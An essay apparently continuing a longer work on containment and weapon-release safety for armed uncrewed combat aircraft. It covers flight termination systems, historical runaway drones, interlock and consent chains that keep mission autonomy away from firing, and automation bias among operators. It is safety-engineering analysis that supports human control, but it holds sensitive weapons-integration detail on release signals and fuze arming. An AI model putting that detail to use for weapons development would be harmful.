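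The limit for one person protects people who live where a stray missile is especially likely to land. If the stray missile always landed in a two-square-kilometre valley with a single resident, the expected number of casualties would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.0005, or 2.5 in a million. This is far below the group limit but more than twice the council's limit for an individual.

For the aircraft itself, the Range Commanders Council (RCC) sets a limit of less than one expected casualty per million flight hours. For two-hour flights, that means fewer than two expected casualties per million flights, which is 50 times stricter than the group limit for a missile launch. RCC 323 also says that the test should be no riskier than one with a piloted aircraft.

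Population and casualty area are fairly easy to estimate, but nobody knows the probability of failure for a new learned controller. The drone standard allows a qualitative judgement when data is lacking, if the person accepting the risk understands the judgement's limitations. It is safer to assume that the failure will happen. In the missile example, this raises the expected casualties from 0.00005 to 0.005, which is 50 times the limit. The range then has to show that containment reduces the risk enough.

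### The runaway Hellcat of 1956

On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched an F6F-5K, a Second World War fighter converted into a radio-controlled target, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. *The Battle of Palmdale*, an account by the X-Hunters, a team that searches for old crash sites, reports that the aircraft took off at 11:34 a.m. and climbed over the Pacific. It did not respond to the controllers' radio commands and turned southeast, away from the empty ocean ahead and towards Los Angeles.

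Two F-89D Scorpion interceptors took off from Oxnard Air Force Base to shoot down the drone. Each carried 104 unguided rockets and no guns. The crews caught up with the drone at 30,000 feet northeast of Los Angeles, followed it over the city and waited for it to reach open country. They tried to attack with their automatic fire control system while turning, but a design fault stopped the rockets from firing. The crews then aimed by hand without gun sights, which had been removed a month earlier because the automatic system was supposed to make them unnecessary.

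Each interceptor fired three salvos, and all 208 rockets missed. The first rockets started brush fires north of Castaic that burned 150 acres. The next fell near Newhall, where they set fire to oil sumps and another 100 acres, and the flames threatened an explosives plant. Another fire near Soledad Canyon burned more than 350 acres. The last salvos hit Palmdale. A fragment went through the front window of a house where a woman was home with her six-year-old son, and a rocket exploded in the road in front of a teenager driving with his mother. Nobody was hurt. Five hundred firefighters took two days to control the fires.

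The attempt to stop the drone caused all the serious damage. The drone itself flew on until it ran out of fuel, then cut three power lines and crashed in empty desert eight miles east of Palmdale Airport.

Neither *The X-Hunters* nor the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* mentions a termination system, and the Navy evidently had no working way to end the flight from the ground. The drone was over the sea when it first stopped responding to its controllers, so a separate receiver that could cut the engine and upset the controls might have ended the flight within a minute. The cause of the lost control is still uncertain, but the Los Angeles Times reports that either the ground transmitter or the aircraft's receiver may have failed. In either case, a termination command sent through the same equipment would have failed too.

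The Range Commanders Council now asks ranges to assess the risks of safety actions themselves, because these actions can endanger people the original fault would not have harmed. A range that plans to use an armed fighter as its last layer of containment has to account for the fighter's missiles when it sets its hazard area.

### The S-70 over Ukraine

On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine filmed one aircraft shooting down another. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported a Ukrainian claim to have shot down a Russian warplane. The wreckage turned out to be an S-70 Okhotnik, an experimental Russian combat drone weighing more than 20 tonnes and designed to fly with the crewed Su-57 fighter.

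A Russian aircraft shot down one of Russia's own drones. According to Kyiv Post, intercepted radio messages indicated that the drone had malfunctioned and that the pilot of an accompanying Su-57 could not regain control of it by radio. As the drone approached Ukrainian-held airspace, the pilot received an order to shoot it down with a short-range missile. *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone* (Kostina and Kizilov, 2024) reports that British intelligence also believed the Russians had lost control.

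Russia shot down its own S-70 drone too late to keep it out of enemy territory, if that was the aim. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) puts the shoot-down about 10 miles behind Ukrainian lines, a distance a jet can cover in about a minute. Debris damaged several homes, though a local official quoted by RBC-Ukraine reported no injuries. Ukrainian forces recovered large pieces of the aircraft.

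On this account, the command link failed and nothing on board turned the drone back. It is not known whether the S-70 had a geofence or a termination system, or whether anyone tried to use one. The War Zone describes self-destruct devices, or more often armed fighters, as normal precautions for such flights. The cause of the malfunction is also unknown, though analysts quoted in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought Ukrainian jamming was possible. Neither government had commented officially.

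Even the purpose of the flight is disputed. Jennings reports in *Ukraine conflict* that unnamed Russian officials called it a test, but photographs of the wreckage showed what looked like part of a glide bomb, which suggests a combat mission. He also cautions that the video does not prove the other aircraft was an Su-57. The flight may have been both a test and a combat mission. If so, the Russians were testing an armed prototype without a cleared area beneath it. A working termination system could have stopped it from flying further but would not have protected the people below.

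### When termination destroys a healthy aircraft

A termination system can itself cause a crash. On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, rolled onto its back and dived into the Californian desert. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that the drone had shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a "death spiral", which surprised the crew of an accompanying F-16.

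NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) records that a drone received arm and destruct commands from a range that had no part in its flight. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. According to Norris, the signal came from a team testing a termination transmitter more than 250 kilometres away, and the drone was high enough to receive it. FlightGlobal reports that the transmitter was at Nellis, in a different range area from Edwards, and that the rules required frequency coordination only within a single area.

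The programme changed its termination method afterwards. RCC 319 now requires the ranges to assign the frequency after coordinating with every affected range, but it also lists three frequencies commonly used at all ranges. Over flat terrain, an aircraft at 40,000 feet can receive signals from a ground transmitter about 450 kilometres away, so its receiver has to recognise which commands are meant for it.

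The Range Commanders Council requires an aircraft that flies itself to stay inside the evacuated area if it loses its flight termination link. Designers could make the aircraft terminate itself when the signal disappears, but then a brief dropout could destroy it. The council's standard allows some aircraft to wait until they have lost both the termination link and the ordinary command link. This prevents some false terminations, but a receiver that mistakes noise for a valid signal could keep the aircraft from ever terminating itself.

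False terminations can outnumber real ones. If a jet runs away once in 1,000 flight hours and its termination system triggers falsely once in 500, the system destroys two healthy aircraft for each runaway. A range might still accept this because the programme bears the loss of the aircraft, whereas a runaway could harm the public. But a false termination that makes the jet suddenly roll and dive also endangers the crew of a fighter flying 500 feet away. Until a programme has good evidence that false terminations are rare, it should keep crewed aircraft well clear.

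### A live weapon on board

One objection to terminating an armed aircraft is that the crash may set off the weapon. The warhead could explode on impact, or the missile's motor could ignite and send the missile somewhere unexpected. Explosive charges in the aircraft could cause either event before the aircraft hits the ground.

The termination standard's rules on rocket motors are a good reason to choose the termination method carefully. The standard forbids a termination action that detonates propellant, and it requires the system to disable every motor that could reach a protected area, including one in the payload. It also covers a motor that separates too early, which could describe a missile that has broken loose from its rail. Forcing the aircraft out of control avoids explosives, but the range has to show that a missile still attached to the tumbling jet cannot light its motor and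 fly out of the area.

Dropping the missile unlit before terminating the aircraft takes time, relies on the release equipment of an aircraft that is already faulty, and creates a second falling object. An inert missile like the one the YFQ-44A fired in July 2026 is a better precaution for early trials, although its motor can still burn or explode.

Even when a jet carries a live warhead, terminating its flight over the cleared area is clearly safer than letting it fly over a town. Recovery crews then have to treat the wreckage as an unexploded weapon.

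### How independent the last layer is

RCC 319 requires a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, or no more than one failure in 1,000 uses. To show this by trials alone, engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive successes. The council instead accepts a system that follows its rules on design, component tests and pre-flight checks. The reliability figure is therefore a prediction, and it is of little use for estimating the risk of faults that affect the aircraft and its termination system at the same time.

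Without a termination system, the missile that is certain to go astray would cause an expected 0.005 casualties. A termination system that fails once in 1,000 uses cuts this to 0.000005, far below the limit of 0.0001. But if one in 100 of the faults that send the missile astray also disables its termination receiver, perhaps by damaging shared wiring, the expected number of casualties is about 0.000055. That is 11 times higher, although the receiver still meets its own specification.

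Some shared failures are outside the vehicle. If range staff rely on the position that the aircraft reports, a faulty navigation system can make a runaway look as if it is on course. The staff may then not know that they need to terminate the flight, even if the aircraft has a separate termination receiver. RCC 323 therefore calls for ranges to check that their own tracking is good enough to support a decision to terminate.

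### Termination without a ground command

An autonomous flight termination system carries its own tracking equipment and a file of rules, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks one. PacSci EMC, which makes such equipment, reports on its page *Flight Termination System* that the US Air Force required autonomous systems for space launches from its eastern and western ranges by 2023.

An autonomous system would suit a fast jet in some respects, because it works even when the command link is jammed or the jet is beyond the reach of ground antennas. It also removes most of the delay from human reaction. In the boundary example, cutting that delay from five seconds to half a second would reduce the range needed by more than a kilometre.

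Flight termination rules are harder to write for a combat aircraft than for a rocket. A rocket follows a planned path, so a large departure from it is strong evidence of trouble. A jet in a mock fight may reverse course or dive at any moment, so the rules can probably rely on little more than position, height and where the wreckage would fall. An autonomous system also cannot account for a fishing boat that has just entered the area unless someone sends it the information.

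The rules need testing as thoroughly as the hardware. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* page lists a validation campaign and test cases for the "mission data load", the file loaded into the system for a particular flight. RCC 319 also requires independent checks of the software, including what happens if a single bit in that file changes. None of this requires machine learning, and a programme would be unwise to use it in the flight termination system, which exists to guard against software that nobody can fully verify.

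For an armed jet, an autonomous flight termination system seems best used alongside ground command. It can enforce the outer boundary if the link fails, and range staff can still end the flight for reasons its rules do not cover.

### Removing the system for combat

Termination equipment adds weight, and an enemy who learned to imitate the command could destroy a whole formation without firing. Air forces therefore have good reasons to remove the equipment before combat, but the aircraft they then fly differs slightly from the one engineers tested.

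Even removing a battery, receivers and wiring changes the aircraft's weight and balance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 after its autopilot miscalculated both. Engineers can replace the missing parts with ballast, but they still have to check that the software has the correct figures and that no other equipment used the same power or antennas.

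The larger change is to the safety argument. RCC 323 is mainly for experimental aircraft, which have no airworthiness certificate to show that they are reliable. A flight termination system partly makes up for this missing evidence, and RCC 323 allows ranges to relax some containment measures as an aircraft matures. But a hundred safe flights with the system fitted do not show that the aircraft is safe without it, especially if range staff had to use the system or the geofence repeatedly turned the aircraft back.

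A programme should therefore fly the aircraft in its combat configuration on the test range before flying it elsewhere. The flights could begin without weapons, near the middle of an area large enough to contain the aircraft until its fuel runs out. A fast jet can cover 300 kilometres in 20 minutes, so few land ranges would be big enough, and the flights might have to be over the sea. If no suitable area is available, the programme needs much stronger evidence that the aircraft will not fly away.

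## Who can release a weapon, and how accidental release is prevented

Premise 6 is that no weapon can be released without an authorised human's action. This differs from containment, which limits the harm a stray missile can do.

Weapon release can fail in three ways: a missile can leave the aircraft without an order from someone with authority, fail to leave when validly ordered, or leave on a valid order but fly at the wrong target. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists accidental firing and firing on unintended targets as separate mishaps. Premise 6 covers only release without authority.

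An interlock holds a circuit open until certain conditions are met. It can prevent that failure because it only has to detect whether an order exists. It cannot assess whether the order is a good one, so if an operator mistakes an airliner for a target drone and consents to the shot, every condition is met and the circuit closes.

Interlocks also make a weapon more likely to fail to release when ordered. Suppose three switches must all close before a missile can fire. Each closes by mistake on one flight in 10,000, and each fails to close on one order in 100. If the faults are independent, an accidental release happens on one flight in a trillion, but about 3% of ordered shots fail. Shared faults make the real chance of accidental release much higher. The trade-off is a good one in a trial, where a failed shot means a lost test point, but it might not be acceptable to a fighter pilot who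 is relying on a wingman's missile.

### From decision to detonation

Sensors detect an aircraft, software combines their readings into a track, and the mission autonomy may nominate that track as a target. A person then decides whether to consent to weapon release.

In a crewed fighter, wires run from the pilot's master arm switch and trigger to the weapons. The master arm switch connects or disconnects release power for all the weapons, and the trigger fires the selected one. Because the wires bypass the aircraft's software, a software fault alone should not be able to fire a missile. General Electric's patent *Store management system and method of operating the same* explains why uncrewed aircraft lose this protection. The switches are on the ground, so their settings reach the aircraft as messages over a data link, and a software fault might cause an action that nobody ordered.

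The patent proposes replacing the wires with three separate paths. The master arm switch generates one message and the trigger generates two, each with its own encoder. On the aircraft, three decoders each control one switch in the weapon's release circuit. The master arm message closes a physical gap in the power line, and the trigger messages turn on two transistors. The weapon receives a release signal only when all three switches are closed. The decoders also take signals directly from the aircraft's hardware, so they can block a launch while the bay doors are shut, whatever the operator has sent. A second master arm station, which range safety staff could operate during tests, can override the first.

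This design is possible, but CCAs may not use it. Equipment that keeps processors out of the critical circuits is already on sale. GE Aerospace's *Stores Management System Datasheet* (2022) advertises a weapon control unit built from chips configured as logic circuits, partly to avoid the cost of verifying safety-critical software.

The missile plugs into the aircraft through an interface called MIL-STD-1760, which the Department of Defense (2003) describes as a common way to connect weapons and aircraft. It carries power, data and a few single-purpose signals. One signal runs in a loop through the weapon, so a break in the loop indicates that the weapon has gone. Another, called release consent, must be on before the weapon will accept a hazardous command such as arming. A launch goes roughly like this:

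1. The aircraft checks the loop and powers up the missile, which tests itself.
2. The aircraft sends the missile its starting position and target data.
3. Just before launch, the aircraft turns on the release consent signal and sends an arming command over the data connection.
4. It checks that all the conditions for release are met and activates the launch mechanism.
5. The loop breaks as the missile leaves.

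A corrupted data message cannot arm the missile by itself, because the release consent signal would still be off. But the signal's name is misleading on an uncrewed aircraft, because "release consent" in MIL-STD-1760 is a voltage on a wire, whereas the safety case uses the term to mean a human action. The *BRU 57 System Performance Specification*, which covers bomb racks for the F-16 and F/A-18, requires consent "from the aircraft" before the rack performs any safety-critical function. With a pilot aboard, that normally means the pilot has agreed. On a CCA, the same rack would respond to the same voltage even if the mission autonomy, rather than a person, had caused it.

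Testers therefore have to trace everything that can turn the signal on and show that each path starts with a person. SAE International's *SAE AIR6027A* gives designers guidelines for applying experience from crewed aircraft to armed uncrewed ones. Copying the requirement for crewed aircraft would not be enough in this case.

The rocket motor has its own safety device, which keeps energy from reaching the igniter until the device receives the right signals. A rail-launched missile ignites its motor while still attached to the aircraft, whereas one carried in an internal bay usually drops clear before ignition.

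The last barrier is in the fuze, which sets off the warhead. Its safe-and-arm device prevents the detonator from igniting the main charge until it senses launch conditions, typically strong, sustained acceleration. If the device needs 10 g for one second, the missile's speed must change by 98 metres per second before the device arms. A missile that falls 1.5 metres from a loading trolley hits the ground at only 5.4 metres per second, so the jolt may be violent but is far too brief to arm the device. Even the shock that the rack specification uses for aircraft carrier operations, a 0.6-second pulse peaking at 6 g, changes the speed by only about 22 metres per second.

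The fuze cannot sense who ordered the launch, so if a software fault fires the missile, the fuze still arms in response to the acceleration. SAE International's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012) allows a fuze to also monitor the aircraft's signals for an intentional release. This helps if a weapon falls off by accident, but not if a fault has turned on those signals. The fuze therefore provides very little support for premise 6, although it does a lot to protect ground crews.

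### The precepts and the weapons safety boards

The precepts guide dates from August 2021 and updates a 2007 edition. Its rules are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should record its engineering reasons and get approval from the official responsible for accepting the risk.

Under Department of Defense rules, AI should not control bomb racks, motor ignition circuits or explosives, or be able to defeat the safety features of a fuze. Arming and firing should require separate messages in the right order, each resulting from a separate action by whoever controls the aircraft. Each weapon should respond only to messages that carry its own identifier. Crews should load and energise weapons as late as possible. These rules suggest the following division of work for a CCA trial.

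| Step | What the mission autonomy may do | What should stand in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Target nomination | Find, track and propose a target | A person who can reject it |
| Release consent | Request it | A control that only a person can operate |
| Master arm | Nothing | A physical break in the power supply |
| Release signal | Supply target data and propose a launch time | The consent circuit and an independent check of position and heading |
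| Motor ignition | Nothing | The motor's own safety device |
| Fuze arming | Nothing | A device that must sense a launch |

The guide has a gap, however, because it prefers human control of firing but does not always require it. The "control entity" that controls the aircraft can be a person or software. One precept allows a weapon to fire with the control entity's consent if a human operator has set or verified the criteria in advance, subject to the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The guide also says that the arm and fire messages "should not originate within the UxS launching platform" (UxS means unmanned system), but software on another aircraft or at a ground station could send them without breaking that rule.

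A programme could therefore follow every precept without establishing premise 6. The Air Force has promised that a human will make every release decision on CCA, which is stricter than the guide. Reviewers should hold the programme to that promise.

Weapons safety boards provide a separate review. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) describes the package of evidence that a programme prepares for three boards: the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board. Department of Defense instruction DoDI 5000.69 requires a joint review process for weapons and lasers in acquisition.

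Reviewers will probably know the motor and fuze of an in-service missile well. On a CCA, the new element is the path that replaces the wires between the pilot's release switch and the weapon. Most of the review effort should go into that path, including any software that can create, delay or repeat a release message.

### Hung weapons, jettison and ground handling

A weapon that stays on the aircraft after a release order can be more dangerous than one that was never armed. The *MIL-STD-1760 Application Guidelines*, which came out of work by Control Data Corporation in the 1980s, distinguish arming from "irreversible commit". Arming prepares a weapon without any irreversible step. After irreversible commit, the weapon either leaves cleanly or becomes a hang-fire, still attached to the aircraft after the firing process has begun.

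A hung missile might light its motor late or fall off on the way home. The aircraft should remove release power, keep its nose pointed into the cleared area and wait for a set time before turning back. The pilot of a crewed fighter can ask another pilot to fly alongside and look. The team testing an uncrewed jet needs a chase aircraft or a camera, because the electrical loop may show the missile as gone when the connector has pulled apart but one hook still holds it.

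Jettison is the deliberate release of an unarmed weapon, usually because something has failed or the aircraft is in danger. For a bomb, this means opening the hooks that hold it. Some rail-launched missiles can be jettisoned only by firing the motor with the warhead unarmed. The missile can still fly a long way, so jettisoning it this way requires the same human consent and cleared area as a shot.

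This creates a difficulty if an engine fails at low altitude. Shedding weight immediately might save the aircraft, but there may be no time to ask anyone. During trials, the mission autonomy should not have authority to jettison even then, because losing the jet inside the cleared area is better than giving software a second way to launch a missile.

On the ground, an accidental release endangers the people loading and unloading the weapon. *MIL-STD-2088B*, a standard for bomb racks, requires a safety interlock that can return to its safe position if the rack loses power or release is no longer intended. The interlock also has a mechanical indicator that the crew can see from 15 feet away in daylight. Moving the interlock to the armed position must not by itself open the rack's hooks.

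When an aircraft lands with an unfired missile, the ground crew must return to an aircraft that was recently ready to shoot. The precepts guide recommends treating an uncrewed system as unsafe until someone has verified otherwise. Fighter pilots traditionally hold their hands up in view while ground crews work on the weapons, to show that they are not touching any switches. A remote operator cannot do this, so the ground crew needs a safeguard it can control itself, such as a plug that physically disconnects release power. The aircraft should also park with its nose towards an earth bank until the missile is safe.

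### What the Air Force meant by "autonomously"

The US Air Force promised that a human would make every weapon-release decision on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In the same statement, General Dale White said the aircraft could run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if the decision and the sequence are separate functions, but how much the operator decides then depends on the parameters.

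A human operator can decide to shoot and leave the launch sequence to software. Suppose the software reports a target, and the operator approves it and limits the shot to one missile, that target, a set box of airspace and the next ten seconds. The operator then gives the order to fire. The software steers the aircraft to a suitable firing position, passes target data to the missile, checks the conditions and picks the exact moment of launch. New Atlas's account of the July shot fits this arrangement, though the Air Force's news release does not describe the exchange between operator and software.

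But White's phrase would also fit a much looser arrangement. A pilot could authorise the aircraft to shoot at anything matching a description of a hostile aircraft within a 50-kilometre box over the next half hour. The pilot would have defined the parameters, and within them the software would choose the target, decide whether to shoot and run every sequence. This is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's promise, unless the pilot's one decision counts as the decision to fire every missile that follows.

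Neither account gives the parameters for the July shot. Those parameters matter more than the word "autonomously" because they determine what the operator consented to. The safety case for a trial should specify them and limit each consent to one weapon, one target and a short period.

### Whether consent ensures human control

People often treat the operator's consent as proof that a human controls the weapon. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

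1. No weapon leaves the aircraft without a person's consent.
2. The person has time to judge the shot.
3. The person sees enough accurate information to judge it.
4. The person can refuse.
5. The person does not simply accept whatever the machine recommends.

Interlocks support only the first. The others concern the operator, the display and the way the team works.

Hobbs and Li define a human-in-the-loop system as one that takes no action without human approval. The human must have time to evaluate each recommendation, so they consider this arrangement more suitable when decisions are far apart. Air combat may not allow that much time. Suppose two aircraft are closing at 600 metres per second, the sensors find the target at 60 kilometres, and the weapon must be released by 30 kilometres. That leaves 50 seconds. If the software takes 15 seconds to identify the target and the communications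 link adds two seconds each way, the operator has 31 seconds to decide. An operator supervising four aircraft whose requests arrive at once has less than eight seconds for each. A test team can avoid this problem by presenting one target at a time and repeating the run if the operator is unsure.

An operator may see a symbol marked "hostile" without learning that the label rests on one weak radar return. If the symbol and the recommendation come from the same faulty data, studying the display for longer will not reveal the error. The operator needs a second source, and on a test range the obvious choice is the range's own radar. Consent to attack a digital target, as in July, does not test whether the operator can detect such an error, because everyone already knows what the target is.

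An operator's refusal has to work as reliably as consent, and the system has to treat no response as a refusal. The precepts guide suggests that ranges consider letting several operators stop a shot. It also describes, as an example, an abort switch that needs two actions in sequence to prevent accidental use. Two actions make sense for a switch that destroys an aircraft, but a command to hold fire should need only one, because the operator may have too little time for a second.

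Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Volunteers with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events the aid didn't report and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

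Horowitz and Kahn found a more complicated pattern in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Training may therefore help, but a short course could leave operators overconfident. Neither experiment used trained crews with real weapons, so the size of the effect in a CCA control room is uncertain.

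In a review of earlier research, Hobbs and Li report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after it makes a mistake. Operators may also rely on it more when they are overloaded, so an operator who is short of time may also trust the automation too much.

In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Every interlock could have worked without preventing the shootdown, because the release was authorised.

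A programme can measure this weakness in its own operators by planting wrong recommendations in simulated missions. If an operator rejects all of 30 planted errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongly accepting one is about 10%. But the errors have to be rare, or the operator will start to expect them. At one error in 50 recommendations, 30 errors require 1,500 recommendations, and the operator still knows that nobody will die. The claim that consent ensures human control is therefore reasonable for a slow, carefully arranged trial, but it needs much better evidence before anyone applies it to combat.

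### When the target changes after consent

Suppose an operator consents to a shot at a target drone, which the display labels as track 17. Before the missile launches, a second aircraft passes close to the drone, and the tracking software confuses the two and moves the label to the second aircraft. The operator's consent is still valid for track 17, which is now the wrong aircraft.

The consent therefore has to specify more than a label. It could cover a target of a stated type, within a certain distance of its predicted position, with no other aircraft nearby. If any of these conditions stops being true, the weapon system cancels the consent and the operator has to decide again. The mission autonomy should not be the only system checking the conditions, since it may have caused the confusion and be unable to detect that anything has changed. On a range, an independent monitor can check them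 using the range's radar.

A target turning at 5 g can be about 600 metres from its predicted position after five seconds (½ × 49 × 5²). If another aircraft comes within that distance of the predicted position, position alone can no longer show which one is the target. After 20 seconds, a target flying at 250 metres per second could have reversed course and be more than 6 kilometres from where the operator expected it. This is a good reason to follow the Department of Defense's advice that a target's authorisation should expire, and to make the authorisation period very short for a moving aircraft.

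Some changes are harder to write into the software as conditions. The drone might keep its identity and course but drift towards an unnoticed boat, or an enemy pilot might lower the landing gear to signal surrender. In either case, the operator would want to stop, but none of the software's conditions would have changed.

The operator can still cancel until irreversible commit, but the cancellation takes time to arrive. If the picture reaches the operator one second late, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another second to return, then nobody on the ground can respond to anything that happens in the last 3.5 seconds before commit. During that interval, the only protection comes from conditions written in advance. A test team can keep other aircraft and boats far enough away that nothing is likely to change in 3.5 seconds. In combat, the operator has to consent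 without knowing what will happen in that time.

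## From inert carriage to the first missile shots

Before anyone can usefully consent to a shot, engineers have to show that the aircraft can carry the missile and launch it without damaging itself. They work through a series of stages, most of which test pilots knew long before uncrewed combat aircraft existed. USAF Test Pilot School's *Stores Certification* (1991), a textbook chapter, covers most of them. (A "store" is anything an aircraft carries on a rack or in a bay, from a missile to a fuel tank.)

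### The usual stages

1. **Fit check.** Does the missile fit? Engineers mount it on the parked aircraft and measure the gaps between it, the aircraft, the ground and any other stores. They also check every plug and pin, and the loading crew's instructions.
2. **Ground tests of signals.** Does the missile receive the right signals and no others? The team sends commands through the real wiring. It also switches on radios and radars nearby, because stray energy can induce a voltage in a weapon and set it off.
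3. **Captive carry of an inert weapon.** Can the aircraft fly safely with the weapon attached, and does the weapon survive the flight?
4. **Simulated engagements.** Do the operator, aircraft and missile exchange the right messages in the right order? The team runs a whole attack, but nothing leaves the aircraft.
5. **Separation of an inert store.** Does the weapon get clear? The aircraft drops a dummy with the missile's shape, weight and balance.
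6. **Guided shot with an inert warhead.** Does the motor light, and does the missile steer to where the target is?
7. **Shot with a live warhead at a real target.** Does the whole chain, including the fuze, destroy something?

A team that skips a stage can still succeed, but a failure will be harder to explain because more things will be new at once.

The Vietnam War made captive carry a test of the weapon as well as the aircraft. Crews often came home without finding a target, so some weapons flew three or four times before anyone dropped them. Fins cracked, fuzes failed and arming wires came loose. Testers responded by requiring a captive flight of at least 90 minutes, including 30 minutes at low altitude at Mach 0.9 or the highest permitted speed. The Test Pilot School warns that this minimum is too short for weapons that will spend much longer in the air. Those could include the missiles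 on a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), if the aircraft patrols for hours and usually lands without firing them.

Engineers can skip some tests if the weapon closely resembles one already cleared on the same aircraft or a similar one. A CCA programme can therefore reuse a lot of data about the AIM-120, which has been in service since the 1990s. It can reuse much less data on the airflow around the missile, because the airframes are new.

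### Safe separation

The Test Pilot School calls a separation safe if the store leaves without exceeding its own design limits or the aircraft's, and without hitting, damaging or unacceptably disturbing the aircraft or its other stores. For a guided missile, an "acceptable" separation must also leave the missile steady enough for its own controls to take over.

Suppose a rack pushes a missile downwards at 5 metres per second. If only gravity then acted on it, the missile would be 5*t* + ½ × 9.81 × *t*² metres below the rack after *t* seconds, or 3.7 metres after half a second. But the air flowing around the wing and fuselage may push the missile's nose up and its tail down, and the tilted missile then generates lift. If the lift reaches twice the missile's weight, the missile stops falling after half a second, 1.3 metres below the rack, and half a second later it is back at the height of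 the rack. By then drag has probably carried it towards the aircraft's tail.

A rail-launched missile flies forwards, and its exhaust may enter the engine. This hot, low-oxygen gas can make a jet engine surge or flame out. Analysts try to predict which speeds, heights and ignition times are worst. Testers record how the engine responds, then inspect the aircraft for burns, corrosion and damage from flying debris.

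The aircraft's balance also changes at once. A 150-kilogram missile hanging 2.5 metres from the centreline exerts a rolling moment of about 3,700 newton-metres (150 × 9.81 × 2.5), which disappears when the missile leaves. The flight control software has to correct the roll and then use the new weight and balance for the rest of the flight. The YFQ-42A crash followed an autopilot's error in weight and balance, which suggests that testers should check this step separately.

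In 1966, according to the Test Pilot School, testers found the safe limits mostly by "brute force". They released a store at one speed, watched the film, then released another at a speed 25 to 50 knots higher. Covering 250 to 450 knots in 25-knot steps takes nine releases, and testing dives or a second store takes more. By 1991, engineers predicted the whole range from wind-tunnel tests and calculations, flew a few points to check the predictions, and needed about a quarter as many flights.

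This method depends on good film. The chapter calls for 128 to 200 frames a second until the store is about 20 feet away, which takes about 0.7 seconds in the example above. It also warns against letting a pilot clear a harder release after watching an easier one, because the store moves too fast to judge by eye. Pilots can still usefully report how the aircraft felt, but a CCA has no pilot, so its instruments have to record every jolt and change of trim.

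### What MIL-HDBK-1763 does

MIL-HDBK-1763 (Department of Defense, 1998) is the handbook on compatibility between aircraft and stores. Engineers use it to decide which data and tests each combination of aircraft and weapon needs. It replaced a military standard of the same number, on which the Test Pilot School based its chapter.

MIL-HDBK-1763 has more force in Australia, where the Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) rule *Aircraft/Stores Compatibility* requires weapon integration to meet either that handbook or two sections of MIL-HDBK-516C, the general airworthiness handbook. Teams can tailor the requirements after consulting a specialist air force squadron. They must also obtain "safe escape" data and procedures, which protect the launching aircraft and any others flying with it from the weapon it launches. Countries have no agreed standard for producing these and accept different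 levels of risk, so the squadron must review foreign data before it is used. When a CCA launches a weapon, the crewed fighter alongside may need a larger safety margin than the CCA does.

The Test Pilot School counts a 5% change in a weapon's weight, or a half-inch shift in its centre of gravity, as significant. An AIM-120's warhead makes up more than a tenth of the missile's weight, so a test missile without one needs ballast or instruments in its place.

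The handbook covers whether an aircraft and a store can work together safely. An aircraft could pass every test in it and still have mission autonomy that proposes the wrong target. This evidence therefore belongs mainly under premise 1 (fitness to fly within stated limits), where the limits include the missile's weight, drag and launch.

### Why an internal bay is harder

A weapons bay hides the missile from radar and keeps it out of the airflow, but the Test Pilot School cautioned in 1991 that internal carriage would not solve every separation problem.

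The bay doors have to open into fast air, and the flow across the open bay can oscillate strongly enough to shake the missile and everything around it. As the missile leaves, its nose and tail may enter the fast air at different moments, which can tip it. The missile has little clearance, so if it tips early it may hit a door or the edge of the bay.

The timing of motor ignition also matters more. If the motor lights too early, exhaust inside the bay could destroy the aircraft. If it lights too late, the missile has fallen further (almost 10 metres after one second in the earlier example) and may be tumbling. A missile that sticks halfway out is also worse than one that sticks on a wing, because the doors can't close and a chase pilot may not be able to see what is holding it.

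### Two early uncrewed releases

The Predator was a slow surveillance drone that a crew flew by remote control. In January 2001 American engineers fixed one to the ground and fired a Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile, from under its wing. They wanted to know whether the blast would damage such a light aircraft, and firing from the ground let them test this separately from any questions about flight. The following month a Predator in flight fired Hellfires at a parked tank on a range in Nevada and hit it.

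Boeing's X-45A, an experimental jet that flew itself under an operator's supervision, was closer to a CCA. In April 2004 it released an inert 250-pound guided bomb from its internal bay over a test range in California and hit a ground target. The bomb had no motor, so the drop tested the bay and the airflow but not ignition timing.

### The YFQ-44A

Anduril's YFQ-44A carries its weapons on one attachment point under each wing. In February 2026, less than four months after its first flight, it was flying with inert AIM-120 missiles. Tests of the link between aircraft and missile followed.

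The Air Force announced the shot on 15 July, which La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026) also gives as the date of the firing. But the official launch photograph, on the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* page, has an identification code beginning 260710. Such codes normally start with the date of the picture, so the aircraft probably fired on 10 July.

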